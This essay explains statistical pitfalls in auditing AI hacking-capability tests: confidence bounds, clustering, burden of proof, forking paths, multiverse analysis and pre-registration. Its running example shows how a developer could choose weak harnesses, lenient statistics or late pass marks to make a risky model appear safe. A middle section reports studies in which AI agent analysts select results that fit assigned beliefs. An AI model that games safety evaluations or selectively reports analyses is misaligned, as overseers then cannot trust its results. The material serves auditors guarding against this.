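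Qiu got better results by taking the correlation from a pilot on other questions. Widening the simple intervals by the square root of the estimated design effect restored coverage to 93% to 98% on the tests that drew on few templates. But the same correction didn't work when Qiu counted success in at least one of 16 attempts, and coverage with 10 templates was only 76%. An auditor who switches from first attempts to repeated attempts therefore can't assume that the old correction will still work.

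### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Pseudo-replication can happen within a single task as well as within a family. Suppose the developer runs all 100 tasks five times and reports 70 successes in 500 attempts. The rate is still 14%, but the simple formula now gives a standard error of 1.55 points. The upper bound is then 16.6%, which looks comfortably safe.

But if the model solved the same 14 tasks every time, the normal bound should still be 19.7%, as it would be after an identical rerun. The 16.6% bound would be right only if the model had the same 14% chance on every task. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. This works in both cases, although it doesn't account for the families.

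Treating repeated trials as independent can make intervals much too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games many times under the same conditions. Intervals that allowed for the shared conditions were typically about four times as wide as those that assumed independence, and 7.6 times as wide when all the models' results were pooled.

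### Who has to prove what

The developer's procedure at least tests the right claim, that the rate is below 20%. A company could instead look for significant evidence that the rate is above 20%, and call the model safe if it finds none. An auditor who inherits a developer's significance procedure also inherits its decision about whether the burden of proof is on those who say the model is safe or those who say it isn't.

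With 100 independent tasks and the exact method, a developer needs a score of 13 or lower to show that the rate is below 20%, while a critic needs a score of 28 or higher to show that it is above 20%. Neither can prove their claim with a score from 14 to 27, so the result goes against whoever bears the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the critic also favors developers who use small tests. On a test of 20 tasks, the critic would need the model to solve at least 8, and a model with a true rate of 30% would fall short of that 77% of the time. If the developer bore the burden instead, the model would pass the 20-task test only if it solved none of the tasks.

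*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that when a model scores zero, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero, and so an upper bound of zero. But a model with a true success rate *p* fails 20 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 13.9%. A developer whose model failed all 20 tasks can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is below about 14%, but not that it lacks the ability. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

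The burden of proof matters just as much when a developer compares two models. Suppose its previous model, which everybody accepts as safe, solved 10 of the 100 tasks and the new one solved 14. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points and the p-value is 0.38, so the developer can truthfully report no significant difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains why this isn't evidence that the models are the same. On a small enough test, no difference would be significant.

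An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the difference is small. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore, and then has to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. A non-inferiority test does this in one direction only, which suits a test of dangerous capabilities because only an increase in hacking ability is a concern. With a margin of 5 points, the developer has to show that the new model's rate is less than 5 points higher than the old one's. The upper bound on the difference is 4 + 1.645 × 4.6 = 11.5 points, well above the 5-point margin, so the same data that gave "no significant difference" fail the non-inferiority test.

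Since both models attempted the same tasks, the developer could lower the bound by comparing them task by task, as Miller recommends. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls to 9.4 points. Without this comparison, and with both models' true scores at 12%, the developer would need more than 500 tasks per model for an 80% chance of passing.

Some tests of this kind are inconclusive. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) looked for distortions in a test of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. For one model, the measured effect was −7.8 points, within a margin of 15.2 points that was wide because there were few questions. The data could rule out neither a real effect nor the absence of one, so the paper calls the result unresolved. An auditor should be free to do the same, even if the contract specifies a pass or a fail.

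### Choosing the margin and the pass mark

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, tells researchers to declare the margin before they run anything, so that they can't choose one that their results happen to meet. *PRISM* (2026) is a good example of how to report a margin chosen late. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were in. All five comparisons met it, but the paper labels the finding exploratory and says that nobody had independently established 7 points as small enough to ignore.

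The pass mark raises the same difficulty. If the developer fixed it at 20% a year before the test, the 19.7% bound could at least have exceeded it. If the developer saw the 14 successes first, it could have picked a round number just above the bound, and a 5% error rate would mean very little. Developers gain from a high pass mark, so it would be better if someone else set it, or if the developer published it with reasons before the model exists. An auditor who can arrange neither can still ask for a dated document containing the figure.

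The auditor can also avoid depending on the pass mark. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support and lets readers decide whether that is tight enough. In the example, the auditor would report that the results rule out rates above 21% if the tasks are independent and above 25% if the correlation within families is 0.3. Readers can use these figures whether they think danger begins at 10% or 30%. The company still needs a pass mark to decide whether to release the model, but the auditor doesn't have to endorse it.

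### What the official guidance asks for

In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals. It also asks them to run several trials of each item and, where possible, to use power analysis to calculate how many items a test needs to detect a given effect. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics.

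The guidance doesn't specify which kind of interval to use, how to treat families of tasks or who should set a pass mark. It also doesn't cover interpreting results or testing AI agents, and the latter would include most realistic hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network plans to give agents particular attention in later guidance. For now, an auditor could follow the advice on reporting uncertainty and still publish the developer's 19.7%.

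Following one part of the guidance can also make another part harder to satisfy. To stop evaluators from tuning prompts on the tasks that decide the final score, the Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final run. If the auditor did this with the developer's tasks, the final run would have about 25. By the exact method, the model could then solve at most one of them and still pass. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more.

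NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a technical report in February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test.

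This distinction gives the developer another way to get a favourable answer. If half the variance in the score comes from the model's changing answers and half from the choice of tasks, the upper bound on benchmark accuracy is only 18.0%. If the model always gives the same answers, its rate on these 100 tasks is exactly 14%, with no uncertainty. Both figures are correct for the 100 tasks, but a claim about cyberattacks needs at least the generalized figure.

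NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages. The method can also expose suspicious questions. It requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. An auditor with one run of one model has too little data to separate hard tasks from inconsistent answers.

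NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft of a second NIST document, which covers running automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, even though changing them can change the score. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary the prompts and conditions deliberately and to treat repeated runs as mandatory. They ran each task five times in their own research.

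### Repairs from item-level data

An auditor can repair several of these faults without running the model again. To replace the normal approximation with an exact bound, or to reverse the burden of proof, the auditor needs only the numbers 14 and 100. The other repairs require item-level data, a file with a row for every attempt that gives the task, its family and the result. The auditor can then use the task labels to average repeated attempts properly, and can compare the two models task by task if there are results for both. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does such calculations from a table of items, using methods it describes as decades old.

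Family labels let the auditor calculate a clustered standard error, but ten families give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A better estimate needs data from other sources, and Qiu found that this can take little effort when other results are public. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of 10 other AI systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two software projects. Results from three systems did nearly as well. If the developer's file has no family labels, the auditor also needs to read the tasks to work out which ones belong together.

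An auditor can't tell from item-level data when the developer chose the pass mark, or whether it tried other ways of calculating the bound before settling on the one that gave 19.7%.

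## Forking paths on both sides

A developer might look at its results, run a single analysis that seems sensible, and publish the bound it gives. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why even that bound can mislead.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the analyst would have run the same test on any other data that chance might have produced. If the analyst picked the test after seeing the data, different data might have led to a different test, and the p-value is no longer valid.

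For example, suppose that the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, and that 50 of the 100 tasks attack websites and 50 attack company networks. An engineer notices that the model did worse on the network tasks, reasons that network attacks do the most serious damage, and tests only those 50. By the exact method, the model passes if it solves at most 5 of them, which happens by chance 4.8% of the time. But if the model had done worse on the website tasks, the engineer would have reasoned that websites are the most common target and tested those instead. The model therefore passes whenever it solves at most 5 tasks in either half. Although the engineer ran only one test, and in good faith, its real error rate is 1 − 0.952² = 9.4%, almost twice the stated rate.

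Gelman and Loken write the test statistic as *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude. The p-value is valid if the analyst fixes φ in advance. The engineer's φ depended on the data, so the statistic was *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). Deliberate p-hacking, or fishing, is calculating the statistic for many values of φ and reporting the best one. Researchers who are told that their choices depended on the data often think they are being accused of fishing, and reply that they ran only one test. The engineer also ran only one test, but fishing would have had the same 9.4% error rate, because testing both halves and reporting the lower result would pass the model in exactly the same cases.

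Ordinary multiple testing is easier to correct than a choice of test that depends on the data. If the engineer reports both tests, readers can count them and demand stronger evidence from each. But if the engineer chooses one test based on the data, nobody has a list of the tests the engineer would have run on different data. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, calls this "multiple potential testing".

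One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women near peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test that one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and used the other days for comparison. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Whichever comparison the data favoured, Beall and Tracy could have felt they were simply following the literature.

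Gelman and Loken think it is fine for analysts to refine their ideas after seeing the data, and say they do it themselves, but they object to treating the resulting p-value as strong evidence.

### Seventy-two versions of one test

Suppose the developer in the running example could have defended any of 4 prompts, 3 harnesses, 3 scoring rules and 2 exclusion rules. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions of the same test. The table gives an invented effect for each choice, in percentage points relative to the developer's own version. To keep the example simple, the effects add together and the scores are long-run averages, with no random variation.

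| Choice | Developer's option | Effect of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | −1, +2 or +3 |
| Harness | 0 | +2 or +5 |
| Scoring rule | 0 | −1 or +1 |
| Exclusion rule | 0 (drops 20 tasks) | +3 (keeps them) |

The developer's version gives the published result of 14%. The 72 versions range from 12% to 26%, with a median of 19%, and 30 of them reach the pass mark of 20%.

Real AI experiments can vary much more. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models that all show the effect and present them as a robustness check. The cost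 of each new version discourages such a search with human volunteers, but with AI agents the search takes seconds and costs pennies.

### The auditor's dilemma

An auditor who has to use the developer's analysis inherits any choices the developer made because of the data. The harm depends partly on whether the auditor has new data. If the auditor reruns the engineer's test on the same 50 network tasks, the model passes again. If the auditor draws 50 new network tasks, the choice of test no longer depends on the data, so the p-value is valid again and the chance of a false pass falls back to 4.8%. New tasks don't fix a weak harness, however. If the developer chose a weak harness because it gave a reassuring score, the auditor still inherits that choice.

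An auditor who is free to change the analysis can try a better harness and follow up surprises. A commenter on Gelman's post described tumour samples in which the day of the biopsy had a strong effect. Samples collected on a Friday had spent longer in the freezer because the laboratory didn't process them until Monday. The commenter would never have planned that comparison in advance.

But an auditor who is free to choose the test design also has 72 versions to pick from. The auditor can report 26% to expose the company or 12% in the hope of being hired again, and can defend every step either way.

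In psychology, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that people who check famous findings have a career incentive to overturn them, because failed replications get published in top journals and successful ones get much less attention. Bryan and colleagues call the deliberate pursuit of a null result "null hacking". A checker can do it while looking rigorous, for instance by using an unnecessarily strict significance threshold or adding so many control variables that the estimates become unstable.

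Bryan and colleagues' case is their own finding that asking people about "being a voter", rather than "voting", raised turnout. Another team tested this twice with much larger samples and reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues then reanalysed the second dataset, which covered four days, using only people surveyed the day before the election because this came closest to their original design. Many of the most obvious analyses of that subset showed the effect. They admit that they aren't impartial, and they used two methods meant to limit arbitrary choices, but they chose that day after the other team had published a null result. Each side had a reasonable argument for the subset that favoured it, and an AI developer and a critical auditor could easily end up in the same situation.

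### Twenty-nine teams with the same data

Even analysts with no stake in the answer can disagree widely. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against players with dark skin.

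The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the background factors that an analysis adjusts for. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, nor peer ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the variation in their results.

Suppose a developer and an auditor were two of these teams, picked at random. The chance that one would report a significant result and the other wouldn't is 2 × (20/29) × (9/28), or 44%. A disagreement between them would therefore be poor evidence that either had made a mistake or acted in bad faith. (A count of solved tasks needs no covariates, so two analysts of the developer's stored results would probably agree more often. They could disagree more if each also chose the harness.)

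A larger study of this kind, in which 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state, explained even less of the difference between teams' results. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors the study's organisers identified left about 95% of the variance in the results unexplained.

### AI agents as analysts

Studies of human teams usually record only the final analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used AI agents as the analysts so that they could log every step. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical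 models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. With 20 agents per persona, there were 160 reports.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions, and often opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two personas was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures.

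The logs show the agents making choices in response to the data. Two agents ran nearly the same simple model and both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted the result, while the agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them in the next round. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent was sceptical only of a result it didn't expect. The two personas' results were almost identical in the first round. The gap between them grew as the agents reacted to what they found, and grew again when they picked a model to report.

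Every agent had to fit 100 models and report one, so the experiment is more like fishing for a result than like one honest analysis. It also suggests that an analyst's beliefs do little harm until the analyst sees results.

Reviewers mostly couldn't tell that anything was wrong. A different AI model checked a summary of each analysis for major errors. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with similar rates for the two sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 of the reports, three reviewers to a report, and 31 passed with a majority of their reviewers. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a company or an auditor could afford to run hundreds and publish the most convenient one.

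Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs alone had a weaker effect. They ran about 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the football data and a METR trial of AI help for programmers, and fixed the quantity to be estimated. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, but telling them to search for supporting evidence had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical persona and the one most eager to confirm it. Beliefs may have mattered less than in the other experiment because each agent carried out a single complete analysis instead of working through 100 models.

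Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had instructions to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. An auditor with the developer's logs can therefore catch some, but not all, selective analysis.

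In another experiment, AI analysts worked from the written method of one of the 29 football teams and could depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, so for that method, at least, the written description left little room for undisclosed choices to change the answer. An auditor can do the same with a developer's method to find out how much of the result depends on details the developer left out.

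Balaji and colleagues compared the code of football analyses with the accompanying reports. The reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in AI analyses and 53% in human ones. An auditor who wants to repeat the developer's analysis exactly therefore needs the code.

### Reporting every path

An auditor can avoid part of the dilemma by reporting many versions of the test. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every combination of defensible choices and publishes all the results. A specification curve shows these results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each. Gelman prefers this approach to a single pre-registered comparison. He recommends presenting all relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model, which estimates them together and pulls noisy extremes towards the average.

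In the running example, the curve would show 42 versions below the pass mark and 30 at or above it. It would also show that the harness matters most. With the developer's harness, 3 of 24 versions reach 20%, and with the strongest, 19 of 24 do. The curve is more useful to a reader than an argument over whether the true score is 14% or 26%, because it shows what the two sides disagree about.

The auditor would need 12 runs of all 120 tasks, one for each combination of prompt and harness, for a total of 1,440 attempts. It wouldn't need 72 runs because the scoring and exclusion rules apply to stored results.

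Miao and colleagues built a specification curve for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses that had passed review. Of the estimates, 71% were negative. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country strongly tended to find a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find a positive one. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so such an interval would have left out most of the uncertainty.

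They also propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among those that other defensible analyses of the same data would have given. A p-value instead compares the result with those that the same analysis might give on other data. The m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If human researchers had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Some of the excess may come from methods that the agents never tried, which about a fifth of the human analyses used.

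In the running example, 6 of the 72 versions give 14% or less, so the developer's m-value is 2 × 6/72, or 0.17. This result isn't unusual enough to arouse suspicion, even though 30 versions contradict the developer's verdict. The m-value can help an auditor detect a cherry-picked result, but a result can be fairly typical and still lead to a conclusion that depends on the harness.

### Who decides which paths are defensible

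Somebody still has to decide which versions belong in the multiverse and how much weight each gets. Balaji and colleagues discuss an objection from the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad, who complained that most multiverse analyses don't justify their alternatives and warned that an uncurated one can become an analytic "black hole".

In the running example, 42% of the 72 versions reach the pass mark. If the auditor rules out the developer's harness as too weak for a danger test, 27 of the remaining 48 do, or 56%. If the developer instead adds two trivial variations on its own harness and counts them separately, the figure is 36 of 120, or 30%. The model behaves the same way in all three cases. The percentages change because the list of tests changes, so they are not the probability that the model is dangerous.

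One reply is to have independent raters decide which alternatives are equivalent, a method by Heyman and others that Balaji and colleagues cite. Balaji and colleagues' own system, ForkSCOPE, lists the choices analysts actually made. They applied it to 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data and found 317 forks, or questions to which analysts gave mutually exclusive answers. Most forks came up rarely, and only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially. Even with just two options each, those 17 forks would produce 131,072 combinations.

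How an analysis estimated standard errors, a part of the significance procedure, was the fork most strongly associated with whether it found bias. That association may not be causal, and the forks together predicted only 29% of the variation in verdicts. The list of forks also varies somewhat by chance, since repeating the final grouping step on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks. However, all 18 forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached came out the same when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the list from scratch.

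ForkSCOPE shows users which forks matter but hides which way each option would move the result, so they have to choose options on their merits. This seems like a good rule for a developer and an auditor drawing up a list together, although Balaji and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users.

Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on a declared set of analyses, and ask researchers to publish how they generated that set. When they rebuilt their own set with another company's AI model, the two versions matched on 93% of the judgments about which human results were extreme. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but both models could still be wrong about which analyses are defensible, because, as Bertran and colleagues warn, language models may share blind spots from their training.

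For a claim about danger, the auditor can avoid some of the weighting problem by separating the choices in the table into two kinds. The scoring and exclusion rules are measurement decisions, and reasonable people may differ over them. An attacker would choose the prompt and harness, and a capable attacker would look for the combination that works best, so it makes little sense to average over weak harnesses if no attacker would use them. With the strongest prompt and harness, the model scores between 21% and 26% under all six combinations of scoring and exclusion rules, so the disputed measurement choices no longer affect the verdict. In a real audit, the best of 12 combinations would owe some of its lead to luck, and the auditor would have to retest it on new tasks before relying on the score.

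## Pre-registration and who writes the plan

A developer or auditor with 72 defensible versions of a test can commit to one before seeing any results. In pre-registration, researchers write down the test and the analysis in advance and store the plan on a website that dates it, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. They can keep the plan private until the study is over. They may still depart from it, but they have to say where and why. Medical researchers have been pre-registering studies the longest, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

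### What a plan has to fix

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing how AI agents behave, from the model to the reporting. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether an agent keeps its memory between trials, or what happens when it refuses to answer. Vaccaro's template for a plan therefore requires the full text of every prompt and a precise model name, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". It also requires the date of access, because companies can change a model without changing its name.

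A plan for the hacking test might contain the following entries.

| Item | Possible entry | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that the company will release | Test ten versions and report the lowest score |
| Harness | All prompts, tools, memory settings and time limits | Weaken the tools after a high score |
| Attempts | Five per task, with one retry if the software crashes | Decide afterwards that only first attempts count |
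| Exclusions | A definition of "faulty", which somebody who hasn't seen the results applies to all 120 tasks | Drop tasks that the model solved |
| Statistic | The share of tasks that the model solves at least once | Pick the most reassuring figure |
| Significance procedure | An upper 95% bound that allows for task families | Pick the formula that gives 19.7% |
| Pass mark | 20%, with reasons | Pick a round number just above the bound |
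| Stopping rule | One run of all the tasks, with no early stop | Stop as soon as the score looks good |

The stopping rule matters even when a developer looks at the results only once before the end. Suppose the model's true rate is exactly 20%, and the developer checks after 50 independent tasks and stops if the model has passed. Under the exact method, the model passes with at most 5 successes in 50 tasks or 13 in 100. It would pass each check alone less than 5% of the time, but it has a 7.7% chance of passing at least one. A plan can allow an early check if it sets a stricter limit for each check.

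Some details have to change along the way, and Vaccaro allows for this with staged plans. For example, a plan might say that if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%, the researchers will switch to harder items from a backup set. They have to write this rule before the pilot. They can also make unforeseen changes, as long as they disclose and justify them.

The template also covers the pilot history, including how many prompts the researchers tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen because the developer may have chosen the prompt that gave the lowest score.

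A plan can cover more than one version of the test. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can register a set of prompts and models along with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. In the running example, the developer could register all 12 combinations of prompt and harness and promise to report the highest score.

### Three ways to divide the work

Vaccaro's template is for researchers who test their own ideas. In an audit, the developer or the auditor could write the plan, or they could agree on one.

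If the developer registers the plan, the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. This removes any choice the developer made because of the results, such as a late exclusion or a convenient pass mark, but keeps every earlier choice. If the plan is to count first attempts, use the normal approximation and pass the model below 20%, then 14 successes pass, and the auditor has to confirm that the developer complied. Registration can even protect a bad statistic, because the developer can accuse anyone who wants a different one of changing the rules after the fact.

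An auditor that registers its own plan can replace the developer's statistic, harness and significance procedure. The plan also limits the auditor's freedom, which makes it harder for the developer to claim that the auditor searched for a damaging result. But the auditor should register the plan before reading the developer's results. An auditor who knows that the model solved 14 tasks at the first attempt can guess that counting five attempts will push it over the pass mark. The developer can also reject the auditor's test as unfair once the model has failed it.

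If both sides agree on the plan and on what each outcome will mean, each has to raise its objections before knowing which side they will help. With 100 independent tasks and the exact method, they might agree that 13 or fewer successes mean the model is below the danger level, 28 or more mean it is above, and anything between is unresolved. Both the developer's 14 and the auditor's 15 would be unresolved. The two sides would probably have noticed in advance that the test was too small, since even a model with a true success rate of 14% has less than an even chance of scoring 13 or fewer. They could have agreed to write more tasks.

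| Inherited choice | Does it go if the developer registers? | Does it go if the auditor registers? | Does it go if both agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that the developer made after seeing results | Yes | Yes, if the auditor collects its own results | Yes |
| Weak harness | No | Yes, if the auditor can build a better one | Only if the auditor objects in time |
| First-attempt statistic | No | Yes | Only if the auditor objects in time |
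| Rule for dropping tasks | No, but the auditor can see it | Yes, if the auditor gets all 120 tasks | Only if the auditor objects in time |
| Significance procedure | No | Yes | Only if the auditor objects in time |
| Pass mark | No, but it predates the results | Yes, but the developer may not accept the new one | Only if the auditor objects in time |

An auditor who agrees to a joint plan may concede too much. The pymetrics auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, so their audit could not show whether it was the right rule. A joint plan seems the best of the three when the auditor is free to walk away. An auditor who isn't might do better to register its own plan, even a modest one.

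### Study 329

A reanalysis of a drug trial shows how much an outsider can find by holding a company to its own plan. In Study 329, conducted in the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) gave 275 adolescents with depression either the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015, *BMJ*).

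*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data using the company's 1994 protocol, as amended in 1996, and reached the opposite conclusion. Neither drug did significantly better than the placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol. On the main depression scale, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points was considered large enough to matter.

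The 2001 article reported significant benefits on only four outcomes, none of which was in the protocol. According to the company's study report, the four came from an analysis plan developed about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this but found no document from the time. A dated public record of the plan would have made those requests unnecessary.

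The reanalysis also shows that an auditor who follows somebody else's plan inherits its weaker methods. The protocol replaced missing values with each patient's last recorded score, which was standard then but is inferior to newer methods. Le Noury and colleagues kept this method and added a newer one for comparison only. An AI auditor could do the same, reporting the bound of 19.7% from the method the developer's plan requires, with the exact bound of 21.0% for comparison.

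The protocol gave less guidance on side effects. It didn't specify a coding dictionary for sorting doctors' descriptions into standard categories, so Le Noury and colleagues had to choose how to classify them. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, Le Noury's team had the original case forms for 34% of the patients and moved some side effects into more serious categories, such as from "mood lability" to "suicidality". The team concluded that paroxetine had increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

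Le Noury and colleagues relied more on their own judgement for that conclusion than for the finding that the drug didn't work. Two of the team had also done paid or expert work for the side opposing GSK in lawsuits over the drug. To guard against bias, the team sent GSK their own analysis plan in October 2013, and GSK approved it that December. They later published their data tables and code. They had a further defence for the finding on effectiveness, because GSK had chosen the outcomes.

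### Large trials before and after registration

Study 329 is one trial, and critics picked it because they suspected a problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). A significant benefit on the main outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

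Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on other cardiovascular outcomes. If their researchers had been free to choose a main outcome after seeing the results, up to about half of the trials could have reported success, a share similar to that of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations for the drop. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to compare a treatment with a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Industry involvement was common in the later trials and should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Every trial switched to registration around 2000, so their data can't separate its effect from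 that of anything else that changed then.

The fall to 8% may also exaggerate the usual effect of registration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. It didn't test the effect of registration, but it suggests that large trials succeed more often than Kaplan and Irvin's later group implies.

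### Registering before the model exists

When researchers register a clinical trial in advance, the patients' results don't exist yet. But anyone with access to an AI model can run an experiment on it many times, keep the version that gives the desired answer, and only then register a plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to limit p-hacking by researchers who use language models to label data. The researchers finish their procedure on current models and register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run it on the first eligible model released. They can't tune a prompt by testing it on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that exploits a quirk of a current model may fail on the next one.

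Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably people had written all of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find AI-written reviews, or to show that people ate less on the second day. Thomas and colleagues counted a model as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

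They tried 11 configurations, including a neutral prompt, prompts that hinted at the desired answer, different randomness settings, and prompts with ten items each. They began with 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026, they registered the data, the configurations, the thresholds and the rule for eligible models. The first of the six eligible models that followed, Grok 4.20, came out six days later and served as the registered test. The other five were follow-ups: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3.

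| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where a configuration hacked a model, across all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Cases where it then failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Configurations that hacked the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Configurations among these that failed on Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

In the registered test, six of seven hacks failed. Across all the models, the protection weakened somewhat against a researcher who chose the configuration strategically. If the researcher registered the one with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed on the next model. With models from only one company, at least 50% failed, although some of these figures rest on very few cases.

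The food diary results are less impressive than they look, because 53% is within ordinary chance variation for 100 pairs. In the paper's published figures, 44 of the 184 usable results on this task (24%) reached that threshold. Configurations that had hacked one model hacked the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time, so many of the hacks were probably luck. This still supports the method, because choosing a configuration that had worked before gained the researcher almost nothing. But the 27% false positive rate is high because the threshold is lenient. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional 5% test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached.

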